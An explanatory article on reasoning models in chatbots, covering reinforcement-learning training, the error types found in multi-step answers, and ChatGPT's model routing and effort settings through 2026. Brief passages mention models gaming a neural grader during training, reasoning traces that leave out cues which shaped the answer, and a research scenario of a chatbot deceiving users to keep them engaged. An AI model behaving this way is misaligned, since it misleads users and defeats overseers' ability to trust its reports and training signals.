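# Reasoning models in chatbots and the reliability of multi-step answers

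## What is a reasoning model, and what can go wrong in its answer?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek now all offer such models to ordinary users. People ask them questions such as which of two phone contracts costs less over three years, or whether to refinance a loan. These questions call for a multi-step answer, one whose conclusion depends on several facts, calculations or inferences in sequence. Such an answer can go wrong at any step, and readers often can't tell where from the conclusion alone.

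### How the model writes, and how training changes it

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across huge amounts of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no statement in that writing is labeled true or false. The model can therefore learn what a sentence about loan fees looks like without learning what a particular lender charges.

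When a model writes out steps first, its later predictions can use them. Once "4,800 ÷ 160 = 30" is in the text, the model can use the 30 just as it uses the question. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on how these models work inside, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) attribute the improvement to this longer text and not to deeper computation per token. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the model wrote 20 instead of 30, everything that follows could use the wrong number just as easily.

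Ordinary language models will also write steps if a user asks for them. What sets a reasoning model apart is further training, most of it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can verify, such as mathematics problems, which removes the need for people to rate each response. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the attempted code against tests, and gave a reward for being right and another for laying out the response in the required format. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

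score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the average, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of the others less probable, with limits that keep each change small. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, that question contributes nothing to training.

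DeepSeek did not reward the reasoning steps themselves. Its researchers also chose not to have a second neural network grade the reasoning, because they had seen models in large training runs find ways to get a high grade without solving the problem. The experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero still developed long reasoning during training. Its responses grew longer, and it began to interrupt itself with "wait" and go back over its work. Over the same training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

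The reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, another round of training on worked examples, and rewards based on human preferences for helpfulness and safety. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary shown to the user. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues described training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train reasoning models.

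Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. Some of the work that Hu and colleagues review finds that the base model, without this training, catches up if it gets enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that training mostly helps the model reach good answers in fewer attempts. Other work finds solutions that the base model never produced. Hu and colleagues tentatively reconcile these findings by suggesting that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only where earlier training has supplied the basic skills. A related finding is that self-checking passages in a reasoning trace mostly confirm what the model has already written and rarely change the final answer, so a phrase like "Wait, let me verify that" is weak evidence that the model verified anything.

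### The model and the product around it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude includes more than a model. The company puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. It may connect the model to a search engine or a calculator, and it may insert notes saved from earlier chats, a feature usually marketed as memory. It also chooses whether the user sees the full reasoning trace, a summary, or nothing.

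These additions change what the same model can get right. The DeepSeek-R1 model of January 2025 could not use a search engine or a calculator on its own, but DeepSeek's chat product paired it with web search within days of its release. They also add sources of error. A wrong loan fee may come from the model, an out-of-date web page, or a note from a conversation months earlier, and a test of the model alone would catch only the model's own errors.

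### A refinancing question

Suppose a homeowner asks whether to accept a refinancing offer and mentions a plan to move in two years. A good trace, abridged, might read as follows.

1. The fees for the new loan are $4,800. (Looked-up fact, from the lender's quote.)
2. The new loan saves $160 a month. (Looked-up fact, from the quote and the current loan statement.)
3. The user plans to move in 24 months. (Fact supplied by the user.)
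4. 4,800 ÷ 160 = 30, so the savings cover the fees after 30 months. (Calculation.)
5. The user will move before then and will not recover the fees. (Inference.)
6. Refinancing is not worth it. (Inference, and the final answer.)

Over 24 months the user would save $3,840, which is $960 less than the fees. Step 5 depends on the unstated premise that moving ends the loan. Real answers contain many unstated premises like this. This one is true if the user sells the house, but someone who moves out and rents it to tenants might keep the loan and continue to save.

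Training with checkable answers applies most directly to step 4, because a program can compare the result of a division with the right answer. It probably helps much less with the fee in step 1, or with the judgment that the model should ask about the house before answering.

### Where the answer can break

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 312 papers and company reports to classify errors by what someone should go back and fix when an answer is suspect. The classification has five headings, and one answer can fall under several of them.

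An unsupported premise is a starting fact that no source supports. If the conversation contains no quote and no search has found one, the $4,800 may just be a typical amount for loan fees. A stale or wrongly retrieved number is also an unsupported premise. Fixing the problem requires finding the source.

An invalid inference is a wrong step from correct premises. The model might divide 4,800 by 160 and get 20, or correctly get 30 but then treat a break-even date after the move as good news. Yu and colleagues group arithmetic and logical errors together because the remedy for both is to redo the step.

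The model can then use the wrong 20 in later steps, which is called error propagation. It calculates that the user will have four months of net gain, worth $640. In the next turn, the user asks about a variant with another $1,600 in fees. The model adds ten months to the 20 and reports a break-even after 30 months, when the right figure is 40. Correcting the original division does not correct either later number. Yu and colleagues count an error as reused only if it is confirmed and a later step depends on it, so a mistake that the model writes down and then drops does not count.

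One of their worked cases shows the pattern in a real trace. The task was to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The trace had the wrong remainder for all four numbers, starting with 29 instead of 1 for 1024, and multiplying them led to a final answer of 27 instead of 3. A reader needs the full trace to find the step where the error began, but even with only a summary or the bare answer, they can work through the problem themselves and see that 27 is wrong.

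An answer may also contradict its own reasoning. Here the trace runs correctly through step 5, but the reply on the screen reads "Yes, refinance." Hu and colleagues list this mismatch among the recurring failures of reasoning models. Agreement between the trace and the answer is little evidence that the answer is correct, since the answer of 27 matched the faulty trace that led to it.

Agreement between the trace and the answer also doesn't establish that the trace produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed reasoning trace reflects what determined the answer, and testing it requires an experiment. One could change the fee in the trace to $1,600, which brings break-even down to ten months, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation is still not to refinance, it came from something other than the calculation, perhaps the common advice that people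 about to move should not refinance. In the studies that Hu and colleagues review, reasoning models often left out of their traces cues that demonstrably influenced their answers, though they were still more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training.

Finally, the system may give an answer when it should have checked or abstained, which means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". If the fee isn't in the conversation and the system can't look it up, asking the user for the quote would be better than supplying a number. Yu and colleagues record this kind of failure only when the answer breaks a rule fixed in advance. If a product's rule requires confirming fees against the lender's document before making a recommendation, an unchecked "don't refinance" breaks the rule even when it is correct.

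Good abstention depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated system gives a hundred break-even dates, each with 90% confidence, about ninety of them are correct. But calibration alone does not protect the user because, as Yu and colleagues warn, a system can register uncertainty and still answer.

To test how consistently people can apply these headings, two members of the research team independently labelled 48 traces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, they scored 0.86 for reuse of errors, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.65 for unsupported premises. The hardest question to settle was whether a fact had adequate support. They could not judge abstention because none of the cases included a rule about when to answer.

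### Hallucination, faulty reasoning and deception

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that neither the evidence nor the model's knowledge supports, such as the invented $4,800. The incorrect division is a reasoning error, and searching for a source would not fix it.

Usage varies, and the differences affect what researchers count. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, have in mind plausible but incorrect statements that a model makes instead of admitting uncertainty. For Yu and colleagues the test is support under the terms of the task, so even a true statement can fail it. If the user asks for an answer based solely on the lender's letter, and the model adds a correct fee from elsewhere, the fee is accurate and still unsupported. Their survey also covers invalid inferences under the broad label of "reasoning hallucination". (Whether reasoning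 models invent facts more often than other models is a separate dispute, which their audit of 58 sources left open.)

Some evidence suggests that the narrower distinction reflects a real difference. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, collected step-by-step answers from ten models and had a language model describe what was wrong with each faulty step. On questions from logic exams, at least 98% of the errors were failures of reasoning. On questions that required linking facts across several passages, at least 97% involved mishandled evidence. The tasks explain much of that split, but it still suggests that a model's performance on one sort of question does little to predict its performance on the other.

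Calling a false statement deceptive makes a claim about why the model produced it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it for treating anxiety. The model could produce the same sentence for different reasons. It may lack accurate information and generate something plausible. It may have access to mixed evidence and side with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. To call the statement strategic deception, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and selects the false statement on that basis.

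Some researchers use "deception" on its own more loosely, for any output that systematically creates false beliefs, including hallucinations. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reserves the word for a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, and Yu and colleagues likewise ask for evidence of goal-directed concealment. The stricter usage seems preferable here because the broad one doesn't distinguish a fee the model hallucinated from a deliberate lie. If a lender's chatbot wrongly recommended refinancing, the error alone would show nothing about motive. It would help to know, for instance, whether the advice changed when the lender would no longer earn the fee.

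### Right answers from wrong steps, and the reverse

Suppose the model invents a fee of $4,000 instead of finding the true fee of $4,800. It calculates a break-even point of 25 months, which is still later than the move, so its advice not to refinance is correct by luck. If the user then asks about staying 27 months, the model would recommend refinancing, although the right answer is still no. Training that rewards only final answers doesn't discourage inventing the fee, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the fee was invented or found.

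*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines correct answers reached with false steps in very hard physics problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions, and 154 of the 237 solutions reached the correct answer. Of these, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The labels are somewhat uncertain, because the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 himself. The models also wrote these solutions on request, so the solutions may be tidier than a model's own reasoning trace.

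Two other studies found more problems, but their methods make the figures hard to apply to everyday use. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models examined another model's traces on competition mathematics. The panel flagged about one defect per trace when the answer was right and nearly five when it was wrong. Most of the defects behind right answers were minor. The panel rated 0.17 per trace as fatal, compared with 2.31 for wrong answers. Pham and colleagues studied questions about supplied texts and found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. That figure can't be taken as a typical rate, because they deliberately filled their test set with traces on which automated judges disagreed.

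Conversely, a model can reason well and reach a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues cite work on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, where models invented connections that were not in the puzzle and then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph. In the refinancing example, suppose the true fee is $3,200 but the model uses an unsupported figure of $4,800. Every step after the first is valid, but the advice is wrong because the user would break even after 20 months and be $640 better off when they leave. Comparing the fee with the lender's quote would reveal the mistake, but rechecking the division would not.

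## How did reasoning models become part of everyday chatbots?

On September 12, 2024, ChatGPT subscribers could for the first time send a question like the refinancing one to a reasoning model. They had to select the model, o1-preview, from a menu, and OpenAI initially limited them to 30 messages a week. o1-preview replied noticeably more slowly than the standard model, GPT-4o. It also couldn't search the web or open files, so the user had to find the loan fee and type it in.

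OpenAI showed these users a summary of the reasoning trace and hid the trace itself, partly to keep competitors from learning from it. In the refinancing case, a summary might show that the model weighed the fees against the savings but leave out the fee amount it used.

### Reasoning becomes free

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Anyone could use it for free in DeepSeek's app by pressing a button labeled DeepThink, and the app displayed the full reasoning trace as the model wrote it. A week later, the app ranked first among free apps in Apple's US store. Many of the people who downloaded it had probably never seen a reasoning trace before.

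On January 31, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users their first reasoning model, o3-mini, through a button labeled Reason. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, so it didn't build the model in response to R1, but competition from DeepSeek may explain why it offered the model to free users. In February, OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning.

Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all added reasoning to their chatbots that same month. They differed in who could use it and how much of the trace they showed.

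| Product and model | Who could use reasoning at launch | What they saw of it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, o1-preview (September 2024) | Paying subscribers | A summary |
| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Everyone | The full trace |
| Gemini, 2.0 Flash Thinking (February 2025) | Everyone | The trace |
| Grok, Grok 3 (February 2025) | Subscribers, then everyone within days | The trace, with parts obscured |
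| Claude, 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Paying subscribers; free users had the same model without its thinking mode | The trace |

Some of these arrangements were short-lived. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it had a smaller model summarize the longest reasoning traces.

### Two models behind one product

By the middle of 2025, paying ChatGPT users had a confusing menu of models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-4.1 joined GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in May, and that o3-pro arrived in June for the most expensive plans. GPT-4o and o4-mini have similar names, but only o4-mini is a reasoning model. OpenAI recommended o3-pro for hard questions that were worth a wait of a few minutes. This advice helped only users who could tell in advance that their question was hard.

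GPT-5 replaced most of this menu in August 2025. It combined a fast model, a separate reasoning model and a router that chose between them, which OpenAI described as "a single auto-switching system". Paying users could also select the reasoning model themselves. The change brought reasoning to many people who had never chosen to use it. Days after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

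This design is attractive mainly because it handles easy questions quickly and cheaply. Without reasoning, a model that writes 100 tokens a second finishes a 300-token answer in three seconds. If it first writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits a minute before the answer begins, and the company pays to generate 21 times as much text. The fast model can also be smaller than the reasoning model, in which case each token costs less.

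But the company then has two models to train and update, and they can become less alike over time. When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reported that OpenAI described the Instant version as warmer and the Thinking version as more persistent on complex tasks. In January and February 2026, OpenAI changed the personality and style of GPT-5.2 Instant but not those of GPT-5.2 Thinking. By March the two no longer shared a version number. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 that month, it moved old Instant conversations to GPT-5.3 and old Thinking conversations to GPT-5.4.

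A user who switched between the fast model and the reasoning model partway through a conversation might notice a change of tone. Switching could also affect the content of the answers. If the fast model had recommended refinancing and the user then asked the reasoning model for details, the reasoning model had to build on advice it might not have given.

### One model with adjustable effort

Anthropic had taken a different approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It argued that the same model should handle both quick answers and long reasoning, much as a person uses one brain for both. In the Claude app, subscribers could turn the thinking mode on or off. Developers building on the model could set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, and the model could stop well short of it on an easy question. The trained model is the same at every setting, and only the amount of text it produces before answering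 changes.

ChatGPT reached this design in stages. In September 2025, OpenAI let users choose how long its Thinking model should reason. In mid-2026, the menu for GPT-5.5 still listed Instant, Thinking and Pro as separate models, and users could turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking on or off. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) then introduced a family of models in three sizes in June: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. They became widely available in July, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT with a smarter GPT-5.6 Sol and unlimited free chats*.

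On August 6, 2026, OpenAI began using a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and reasoned answers in its Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set the reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives consistency as a reason, saying that at higher effort the model should seem to take more time without changing its tone or style. Its example is a question about whether a cyclist will get soaked on the way to the beach. GPT-5.5 Instant lists weather details, while Sol answers in a few sentences and identifies the wind as the bigger problem. Because the example compares Sol with an older model, it doesn't show whether Sol sounds the same at low and high effort.

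A single model should make the tone more consistent, since the same training shapes every reply. It should also make the effect of the slider easier to interpret, because a user who asks the same question at two settings gets both answers from the same model. The disadvantage is cost, because easy questions go to the full-sized model even at the lowest setting, and the company saves money only by having it write less.

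OpenAI limits that cost by giving users different models depending on their plan. In the same August update, Luna became the default for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. These users also got a Think button, which makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch them to Sol. So when a free user and a Plus subscriber both ask for more reasoning, they still get answers from models of different ability.

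The Decoder, a technology news site, doubted that the slider would help much. It argued that users had largely ignored the old model menu, even though choosing a model probably mattered far more than choosing among five levels of reasoning would. Altman's figures support the claim that users ignored the menu, since so few people used reasoning models when they had to select them. The figures also suggest that many subscribers will leave the slider at its default setting. That setting has mattered more since September 14, when OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users to reasoning automatically, except for safety purposes.

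ChatGPT's Chat tab, meant for ordinary conversation, moved to GPT-6 on October 7. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported that the rollout would include free users. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol at every effort level except the highest, Pro, which used the more capable GPT-6 Astra, so moving from Extra High to Pro still changes the model.

The next version, GPT-6.2, followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would lower the cost of reasoning without lowering the effort setting. That launch was for developers and for Work and Codex, ChatGPT's tools for longer projects and programming. On November 24, OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to the Chat tab. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, lists better web research among its improvements.

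### How one reply came to contain dozens of steps

While these menus were changing, companies also connected reasoning models to tools. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a set format, such as a search query or a short program. The product's software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then continues and may make another request based on the result. A reasoning model can repeat this cycle many times before the user sees an answer.

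OpenAI's deep research feature, launched in February 2025, could work this way for 5 to 30 minutes before delivering a report. In April, o3 and o4-mini brought the same approach to ordinary ChatGPT questions. By June, o3-pro could search the web, analyze files, interpret images and run Python programs. OpenAI noted that these tools usually made it slower than its predecessor, o1-pro.

The number of calls grows quickly. Suppose the homeowner uploads a loan statement and asks for a comparison of six lenders. The model makes one call to read the statement. For each lender, it then runs one search, opens three pages and calculates a break-even date, which makes five calls per lender and 31 in total. The user may see only a short table and a recommendation, and couldn't tell from the table if one of those pages listed last year's fee.

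Running a program makes the division in the refinancing example safer, but a search can still return the fee for a different loan.

Free users in the US have also been able to connect their bank and other financial accounts to ChatGPT since October 2, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The model could then get the homeowner's current monthly payment from those accounts without the user typing it. Since September, ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or more reasoning, so spoken answers can involve the same hidden work.

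Some newer features let users see or redirect part of this work. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, could show a plan before it finished its answer. If the plan mentioned typical loan fees, the homeowner could interrupt and tell the model to use the lender's quote. In October, GPT-6 Pro became able to divide a task among several agents, which are copies of a model working on separate parts at the same time. Users can follow the agents' progress and open each finished part to see what the agent did. This gives users far more to inspect than o1-preview's summary did, but checking several agents' work takes time that many users hoped to save.

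Another October change lets GPT-6 start answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, then add what it finds, according to OpenAI. This shortens the wait, but the first paragraph of an answer may rest on less evidence than the last. Someone who reads "don't refinance" and closes the app could miss a fee that the model found 20 seconds later.

Google brought a similar combination to people who may never have chosen to use a chatbot. In May 2024, it introduced AI Overviews to US users, placing generated summaries above the ordinary search results. A year later, Google opened AI Mode, a conversational version of search, to everyone in the US. AI Mode breaks a question into parts and runs many searches at once before replying. At launch, free users could ask it a multi-step question without choosing a reasoning model or setting an effort level, and got a reply with links to web pages.

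### ChatGPT in December 2026

What a ChatGPT user gets now depends mostly on their plan. While GPT-6.2 is still rolling out to some accounts, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the following levels for the Chat tab.

| Plan | Model for instant replies | Options for more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | Think button, also using Luna |
| Plus | GPT-6.2 Sol | Medium and High, using the same model |
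| Pro, Business and Enterprise | GPT-6.2 Sol | Medium, High and Extra High, using the same model; Pro, using GPT-6 Pro |

OpenAI's documents conflict about the first row. The October release notes list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, but the more recent help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna. Free users therefore can't tell from these documents whether a published test applies to the model they are using.

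The model can also vary within the paid rows. Subscribers can still select GPT-5.6 Sol, and a conversation set to that model stays on it. Users who choose "Latest" move to each new model when it is released. Two colleagues with the same plan and slider setting may therefore get answers from different models.

Usage limits can also change which model answers. Free and Go users have unlimited ordinary text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but paid plans limit use of the higher reasoning levels. When a subscriber reaches a limit, ChatGPT may switch to another model. On the $200-a-month Pro plan, for instance, someone who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 at Medium effort, an older model at a lower setting.

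## Who decides how much thinking a question gets?

When the homeowner asks about refinancing, the answer may take three seconds or a minute, depending on how much thinking the question gets. ChatGPT users made that choice themselves until August 2025, when GPT-5's router began making it for them. OpenAI removed the router for free users four months later and ended most automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. The choice is now back with users, so people who leave ChatGPT on Instant get a quick answer however hard the question is.

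### From message to model

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the GPT-5 router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and any explicit request from the user. Writing "think hard about this" could therefore change which model answered.

The router had to choose a model before either one had worked on the question, and a question can look easier or harder than it is. "We're moving in two years, is this offer any good?" reads like small talk, but answering it requires finding a fee in the lender's quote, doing a division, and making an assumption about what happens to the house. A page of algebra may look much harder but be a textbook exercise that the fast model can do.

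OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct, when it had measured that. The first two signals depend on users noticing a problem. If the fast model wrongly tells a homeowner to refinance and the homeowner says thanks, the exchange looks like a success. Measuring correctness could help catch such errors, but presumably only on questions where OpenAI can establish the right answer.

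William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models goes back to around 2018. He added that GPT-4 may have had a router too, but that outsiders can't tell because they can't see how OpenAI's products work inside.

Usage limits can override the choice of model. Once a GPT-5 user reached the limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. OpenAI kept using fallbacks for later models. From March 2026, paying users who reached their GPT-5.4 Thinking limit got GPT-5.4 mini, and in July GPT-5.5 Instant Mini became the fallback for people who reached their GPT-5.5 Instant limit. Neither fallback appeared in the model menu. A weaker model might therefore still answer a hard question, even if the router had correctly identified it as hard or the user had selected Thinking.

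The limits changed again this month. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers now have one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Instant replies don't count toward it. Keverenge (2026) points out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that hours of coding could leave a subscriber with less of the allowance for demanding questions in ChatGPT. Subscribers who use it up can still chat in instant mode, 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 开始合并 ChatGPT 聊天 / 工作模式* for the Chinese news site DoNews. So a homeowner who spends the afternoon on a Codex project may have only instant mode left for the refinancing question that evening, unless they buy credits or wait.

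It isn't clear how many people will run into this. OpenAI expects most users to wait for a reset no more often than before. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, but OpenAI's forecast could be right even if a few heavy users complain. Still, if every reasoned answer uses up some of the allowance, subscribers have a reason to stay in instant mode even when they suspect a question is hard.

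Since April 2026, ChatGPT has also had a feature called Fast answers for common factual questions, such as which team has won the most Super Bowls. If the system has a high-confidence answer ready, it gives that answer without consulting the user's past chats or memory. Users can turn the feature off.

### Two kinds of mistake

A router can send a hard question to instant mode, where the answer is more likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a data analysis that an earlier Instant model got completely wrong and its larger reasoning counterpart handled better. A router can also send an easy question to a reasoning model, which makes the user wait longer for an answer that is no better.

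An invented example shows how the two mistakes trade off. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and instant mode gets 40% of the hard questions wrong while reasoning mode gets 10% wrong. Both get 3% of the easy questions wrong.

Out of 1,000 questions, 900 are easy, and they produce 27 wrong answers whichever mode handles them. The 100 hard questions produce 40 wrong answers if they all go to instant mode, which makes 67 in total, or 6.7%. If the router sends 70 of the hard questions to reasoning, those produce 7 wrong answers and the other 30 produce 12. The total is then 46, or 4.6%. If all 100 go to reasoning, the total is 37, or 3.7%. In general:

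overall error rate = 6.7% − 3% × (share of hard questions sent to reasoning)

This formula leaves out the time users spend waiting. Suppose reasoning adds a minute to each answer. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, adds some easy questions that the router sends to reasoning by mistake.

| Questions sent to reasoning | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Added waiting per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
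| None | 67 | None |
| 70% of hard ones, 5% of easy ones | 46 | 115 minutes |
| All hard ones, 20% of easy ones | 37 | 280 minutes |
| All | 37 | 1,000 minutes |

Going from the second row to the third prevents nine wrong answers and adds 165 minutes of waiting, 135 of them on easy questions. A company can move between these rows by changing how hard a question must look before the router sends it to reasoning. A router that tells hard questions from easy ones more accurately would reduce both wrong answers and unnecessary waiting, but with a given router, the company has to accept more of one to get less of the other.

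Users notice a wait immediately, but a homeowner who follows bad refinancing advice may find out two years later or never. A company that judges its router by whether users return the next day will therefore tend to send too few questions to a reasoning model.

The benefit of routing also varies from person to person. Someone who asks hard questions half the time would get 21.5% wrong answers from instant mode alone, and 6.5% if every hard question went to reasoning. The router could therefore reduce that person's error rate by 15 percentage points, five times the average reduction.

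A better instant mode makes routing less important. If instant mode got only 20% of the hard questions wrong, the overall error rate without routing would be 4.7%, almost the same as the original system achieved by routing 70% of the hard questions. The example also assumes that reasoning helps with every kind of hard question, but it may not help when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know.

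### What happened to ChatGPT's router

Altman wrote on August 8, 2025, that the router had been out of service for much of the previous day, when GPT-5 came out, and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the same update, which Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, Altman promised to adjust the router's "decision boundary", make it clearer which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. His remark about GPT-5 is an impression, but it fits the arithmetic above. The models hadn't changed, yet people found the product worse when the software that chose between them stopped working.

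OpenAI soon let users choose among three modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that Altman expected most users to want Auto, which kept the router. The Decoder objected that users have to compensate when a router fails, and that this could be more complicated than the old menu.

According to Altman's figures on daily use, the router got more people to use reasoning. But those figures can't be used in the formula above, because they count people, not questions. They don't show how many of the routed questions were hard, or how many hard ones the router missed. Some of the increase may have come from people manually selecting the new model to try it in its first days.

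On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, and they had to select Thinking from a menu if they wanted reasoning. OpenAI said in its release notes that the purpose was to "maximize choice", although free users could already choose a mode.

The Decoder, relaying a report by WIRED, gave a different reason. One unnamed source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to respond. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, which is consistent with the source's account. The Decoder also pointed to cost, since reasoning is expensive and free users don't pay for it. All of these reasons could be true, but none is evidence that the router was sending the wrong questions to reasoning models.

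If free users went back to their earlier habits, almost all of their hard questions went to instant mode. This may have affected their answers less than it seems, because a month earlier OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 Instant what it called "light adaptive reasoning" for tougher questions. If GPT-5.2 Instant kept this ability, some hard questions still got a little reasoning even without a router.

Around the same time, OpenAI added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. The Decoder thought the button served only to keep people engaged, and advised anyone who wanted a good answer to ignore it. That seems too harsh, because the button is sensible when an easy question triggers reasoning by mistake, though it is risky when the user can't tell whether the question is easy.

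### Routing sensitive conversations

Besides difficulty, sensitive or emotional content could also lead ChatGPT to switch models. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could send such messages to a reasoning model, or to a GPT-5 model designed for those conversations. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reposted in Willison, 2025). Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from a different model when the conversation became personal.

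In October, OpenAI reversed part of this. It had updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to signs of distress, and reported that Instant now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI began sending these messages to Instant, which could reply sooner, unless the user had selected a reasoning model.

The Decoder listed the loss of this safety routing among the drawbacks of the December withdrawal. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because the messages were already going to an instant model by then. In its defense, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat its reasoning models on most safety benchmarks.

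Later tests suggest that an instant model's skill here may not carry over to its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI did not see more bad responses in trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The comparison doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped, but it suggests OpenAI should recheck a rule like "send distress to Instant" with each new model.

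### When the same setting bought less thinking

Subscribers who selected reasoning didn't fully control how much they got. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking had several levels of thinking time, including Light, Standard and Extended. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced Extended in the same update. OpenAI reduced Standard slightly again on February 3 and restored Extended the next day.

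For 25 days, people who had asked for extra thinking got less of it than before under the same label. A subscriber who had tested the product in December was, in effect, using a different setting in January. These users were also the most likely to care, since they had changed a setting to get more thinking. OpenAI explained the changes in a note dated February 4 but gave no figures for their size, so nobody outside the company could work out how much they affected the answers.

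OpenAI says it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on experiments that weigh answer quality against speed. It also warns that thinking time isn't comparable across models because it tunes each one separately. The labels changed in June 2026, when Standard became Medium, Extended became High, Heavy (the highest level) became Extra High, and Light disappeared. These labels rank the levels but don't specify an amount of reasoning, so "High" on one model could involve less reasoning than "Medium" on another.

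### The slider and the Think button

Paying users kept automatic switching nine months longer than free users did, though toward the end it was an optional setting. In August 2026 they got a slider with five positions, which Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026) lists as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Like the Think button for free users, the slider requires the user to choose before seeing an answer.

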